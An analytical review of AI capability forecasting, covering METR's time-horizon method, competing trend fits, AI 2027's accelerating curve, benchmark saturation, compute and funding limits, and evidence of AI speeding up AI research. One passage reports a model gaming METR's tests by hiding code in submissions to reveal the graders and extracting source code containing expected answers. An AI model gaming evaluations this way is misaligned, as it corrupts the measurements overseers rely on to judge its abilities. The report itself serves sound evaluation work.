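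Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest to people. A METR test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, gives this some support. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Their 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Six AI models, which could spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions. But they started from the 78th record, after people had found most of the easy improvements, so the test shows little about what they would have achieved on a fresh problem.

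Revenue could make the loop stronger than the software equation allows, because better AI earns more money to spend on chips. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the research loop. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other fields produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent it if automation spread quickly enough. This result is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which Basil Halperin also worked on, because that calculation doesn't assume full automation.

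In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of Cunningham's team write that none of the reasons to expect a fizzle is backed by overwhelming evidence, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The link they know least about is how much a more capable model speeds up research on algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both, to learn whether scarce computing limits the feedback loop. This survey would cost much less than an experiment.

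## Extrapolating measured AI abilities, 2019 to 2026

The intelligence explosion argument is based on a mechanism and has little data behind it. Other forecasters extrapolate from data, mostly METR's time horizons since 2019, to predict when AI will be able to do a month of a programmer's work. Their dates differ by years, depending on which models they include and which curve they fit. The data have become less reliable since early 2026 because the newest models can do almost all of METR's tasks.

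### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method, which has three steps:

1. Skilled programmers and engineers attempt each task against the clock. The shortest tasks take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
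2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A logistic curve relates the model's success rate to task length.

The curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the length at which p is 0.8, was four to six times shorter.

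Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, which makes β about 0.86. The curve gives it a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about 35 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

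When a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, it often succeeds every time at some of them and fails every time at others. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a task therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

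### Several doubling times from one series

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A task set that happens to be easy for AI raises all the horizons together, so it shifts the line without changing its slope much.

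In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The table shows the doubling time for different starting years. The last column extends each new trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its horizon was 320 minutes on the new tasks, so reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) takes five more doublings.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | One-month horizon |
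|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast date by almost a year and a half, and the choice of tasks matters too. Switching to the new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent trend steeper although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

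The forecast also depends on where the extrapolation starts. Kwa and colleagues extended the fitted line, which lay below the newest models, and got a central date of mid-2029. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts of technology costs were more accurate when they started from the latest value instead of the fitted line.

Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days after Opus 4.5, was an early test of the three trends, which predicted time horizons of 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours. METR measured about 12 hours. This favours the trend fitted to the shortest window, but only weakly, because the measurement's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours includes all three predictions (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

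### Measurements above 16 hours

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a setting that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. At one doubling every 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of growth, so it matters much less than the width of the intervals.

A larger problem is that METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if the model fails at a fair number of tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so the data put little upper limit on its estimate. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counted only 14 tasks between one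 and four hours, the range that decided most of the 2025 estimates. Because the topics of those tasks were public, an AI company could train a model on similar ones and raise its score, perhaps without meaning to.

Cheating makes the estimates less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's estimated time horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these attempts. If horizons double every four months, that range equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considers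 none of the values reliable.

Forecasters who leave out the unreliable readings create another error. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents affect the software business, follows METR's rule and fits a trend without models whose horizons exceed 16 hours. The rule removes models for scoring well but keeps new models that scored worse. The longer forecasters apply it, the more it will make progress look slower than it is.

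Adding longer tasks may not restore the old scale. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that METR can easily extend its tests beyond the present maximum of about 30 hours. They also see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with the logarithm of human time. If 50-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 20-hour tasks, a small improvement in AI would produce a large jump in the horizon.

### The accelerating curve of AI 2027

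In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems outperform the best human programmers by early 2027. One of the models behind it extended METR's series and gave large weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Such a curve has a finite-time singularity. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. The table shows how long it takes to reach a one-month horizon from two very different starting points.

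| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter delays the date forecast by the exponential curve by more than four years, but the date forecast by the accelerating curve by only 15 months. The accelerating curve gave early dates from almost any starting horizon, so its assumed shape influenced the forecast more than METR's measurements did. A physicist who blogs as titotal made this a central point of a long critique in June 2025, and also thought there was little evidence for that shape.

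The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but they defended the idea of acceleration. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Kwa and colleagues make the same point. If such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. But this doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last instead of 2% less.

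The scenario's numbers for 2025 were too high. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, noted that the accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August. GPT-5.2, released in December, had a 50% horizon of about six hours, which suggests an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. In the scenario, AI models also solved 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of August, but the actual figure was about 75%. When members of the AI Futures Project graded the scenario in early 2026, they found that the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted speed.

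These misses are stronger evidence against the predicted dates than against the shape of the curve. METR's doubling times did get shorter after 2023, as they would on an accelerating curve, but a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one would explain that equally well.

### S-curves fitted to the same series

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. They concluded that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

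Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the S-curve, as they acknowledge, because they minimised the error in minutes, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon. A tenfold error in GPT-2's two-second horizon is tiny in minutes, so the newest few models largely determine their fit.

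An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's old tasks, the leading models had horizons of 94 minutes in April 2025 and 109 minutes in July, so the curve must level off at about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and had a horizon of almost five hours on the same tasks. The interval around that estimate was wide enough to include values below the ceiling, so it didn't refute the curve on its own. The estimate for Opus 4.6 did, because even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is well above the ceiling. METR published that estimate 11 days after the paper's date.

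Ge and colleagues also proposed modeling an AI system's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason step by step, each following its own S-curve. They dated the inflection point of basic ability to 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning to 6 June 2026. The product can look exponential for a while, because reasoning speeds up as basic ability slows down. Once both have leveled off, growth stops unless developers find a new factor to multiply by.

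The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The last model in the data had a horizon of just under three hours, and doubling that every seven months gives about six hours by July. METR measured 12 hours in February and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, so both curves were probably too low before they separated. The predicted slowdown after June is harder to check because the later measurements are so poor.

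Ge and colleagues said they aimed only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast. That point still holds, although the dates they projected proved wrong. METR declines to fit an S-curve because it sees no slowdown in the data, and because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings, as with oil and solar power.

### Why test scores flatten at 100%

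Some S-curves in AI data come from the tests themselves. Most tests report the share of problems that a model solves, which can't exceed 100%. In July 2025, for example, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set.

Suppose that the score p depends on ability through a logistic curve, so that ln(p / (1 − p)) rises by the same amount every month. Going from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months then takes a steady rise of 0.475 a month:

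| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 26% | 48% | 70% | 86% | 94% | 98% |

Ability grows at a constant rate, but the score gains 22 points between months 4 and 6 and only 4 between months 12 and 14. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to the scores would correctly predict that they level off at 100%, but could not use the curve to predict how quickly models will solve the next, harder set of problems.

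The Epoch Capabilities Index has no upper limit. It puts the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a common scale, so a harder test extends the scale upwards. But as Nguyen and Fithian note, a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work. They also used METR's data to estimate abilities on a scale of this kind, without converting them to human time. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. A steady rise in ability on such a scale therefore corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the horizon. Even without an upper limit, an index needs problems that the best models can't solve, or it loses precision as the time horizon did.

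### A faster trend in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on Epoch's index have risen about twice as fast as AI models' scores did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of this acceleration.

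If the index and the logarithm of the horizon rise together, an index rising twice as fast would mean a horizon that doubles in half the time. But a year is a short time to measure a new slope. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in speed. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released, and outsiders can check little of it. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

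Two weeks later, METR published new measurements of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. This is further evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for work that a computer can check.

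### Computing, money and power

These trends persisted while developers rapidly increased the computing power used in training. Kwa and colleagues expected that limits on computing power would eventually slow the trend and that automated AI research would speed it up.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. It identified electricity and chip supply as the tightest limits, and developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. In a 2025 report with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. The upper figure is about 3% of average American electricity use.

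Funding will probably become a limit soon after that. Epoch researchers found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, the cost would reach about $14 billion in 2030 and $1.1 trillion in 2035, which is more than 3% of present American output. Spending on one model can't keep growing that fast far into the 2030s unless AI has greatly enlarged the economy by then.

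The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that growth could slow sooner. Reinforcement learning at first took up only a tiny share of the computing used for training, so developers could afford to increase it a thousandfold. Once it uses about as much computing as the rest of training, each further tenfold increase requires a training run many times larger. On this view, the 89-day doubling time since 2024 partly reflects a gain that developers can't repeat, and doubling times measured over longer periods are better guides to the future.

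METR's November assessment found no sign of such a slowdown at Anthropic up to October. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from additional AI labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power holds back research. He still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later, especially if some new methods work only in ever larger models. His caution seems right, because one fast year is consistent with Ord's argument if AI labour made up for the fading gains from reinforcement learning, and nobody outside the companies can separate the two effects.

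### Forecasts that were too low, and dates that moved later

Forecasts of AI test results have often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts' average was 8.6% and the superforecasters' was 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

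Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors and now works at METR, also underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written a month after she made her forecasts for 2026, she says that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but by May METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic, although the low end of its interval is 1.3.

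Some forecasts of general AI moved later even though progress on tests was faster than most people expected. In December 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an even chance that the first general AI system would arrive by 2031. By July 2026, their median date was October 2032.

These two records don't necessarily conflict. The Metaculus question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a long conversational test with expert judges and assemble a complicated model car. Fast progress in programming helps with only part of that. The forecasters whose predictions were too low had predicted scores on defined tests, while Metaculus users were also predicting the step from such scores to general ability.

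### What a horizon implies about real work

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take people 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR says AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people or models could each take one.

METR timed people who were new to each task, as a newly hired contractor would be. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than METR's own staff to make repairs to METR's software. A task that counts as three hours on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the code 10 to 36 minutes. AI models succeeded on these repairs as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the staff's times would predict. The published horizon is therefore much too long for judging whether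 a model can replace an experienced employee.

The time horizon is also shorter for higher success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observes that models reach an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length about 14 months after they reach 50%. That lag is two doublings of the horizon at the old rate of seven months each, so it would be about eight months if the horizon doubled every four. METR's trends for 50% and 80% success are nearly parallel, so the lag doesn't grow.

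The tasks are also tidier than most work, since a program has to be able to grade them. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the tidier ones, which is reasonable evidence that the trend extends a little beyond tidy problems. METR later found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it.

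The time horizon is much less informative outside software. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at very different levels. On tasks that involved understanding videos, the time humans needed barely predicted whether a model would succeed, so a time horizon had little meaning. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found the same weak link between human time and model success across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

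METR's newest tests depend more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is a large part of AI research, so a model could have a very long time horizon on checkable tasks and still need people to direct its research.

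Comparing the cost of AI and human work provides another check. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on a person produce the same improvement. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the estimates for six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, even the highest estimate would pay for only about 22 hours of human work.

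Some companies have begun to measure horizons on their own employees' work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technology investor Ramez Naam finds that OpenAI's and Google's internal data show far shorter horizons than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would suggest. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either predicts. Four months is too short to establish a trend, and employees may give newer models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. If the gap in growth persists, however, a forecaster who extends METR's line will predict test results fairly well but place the automation of research years too early.
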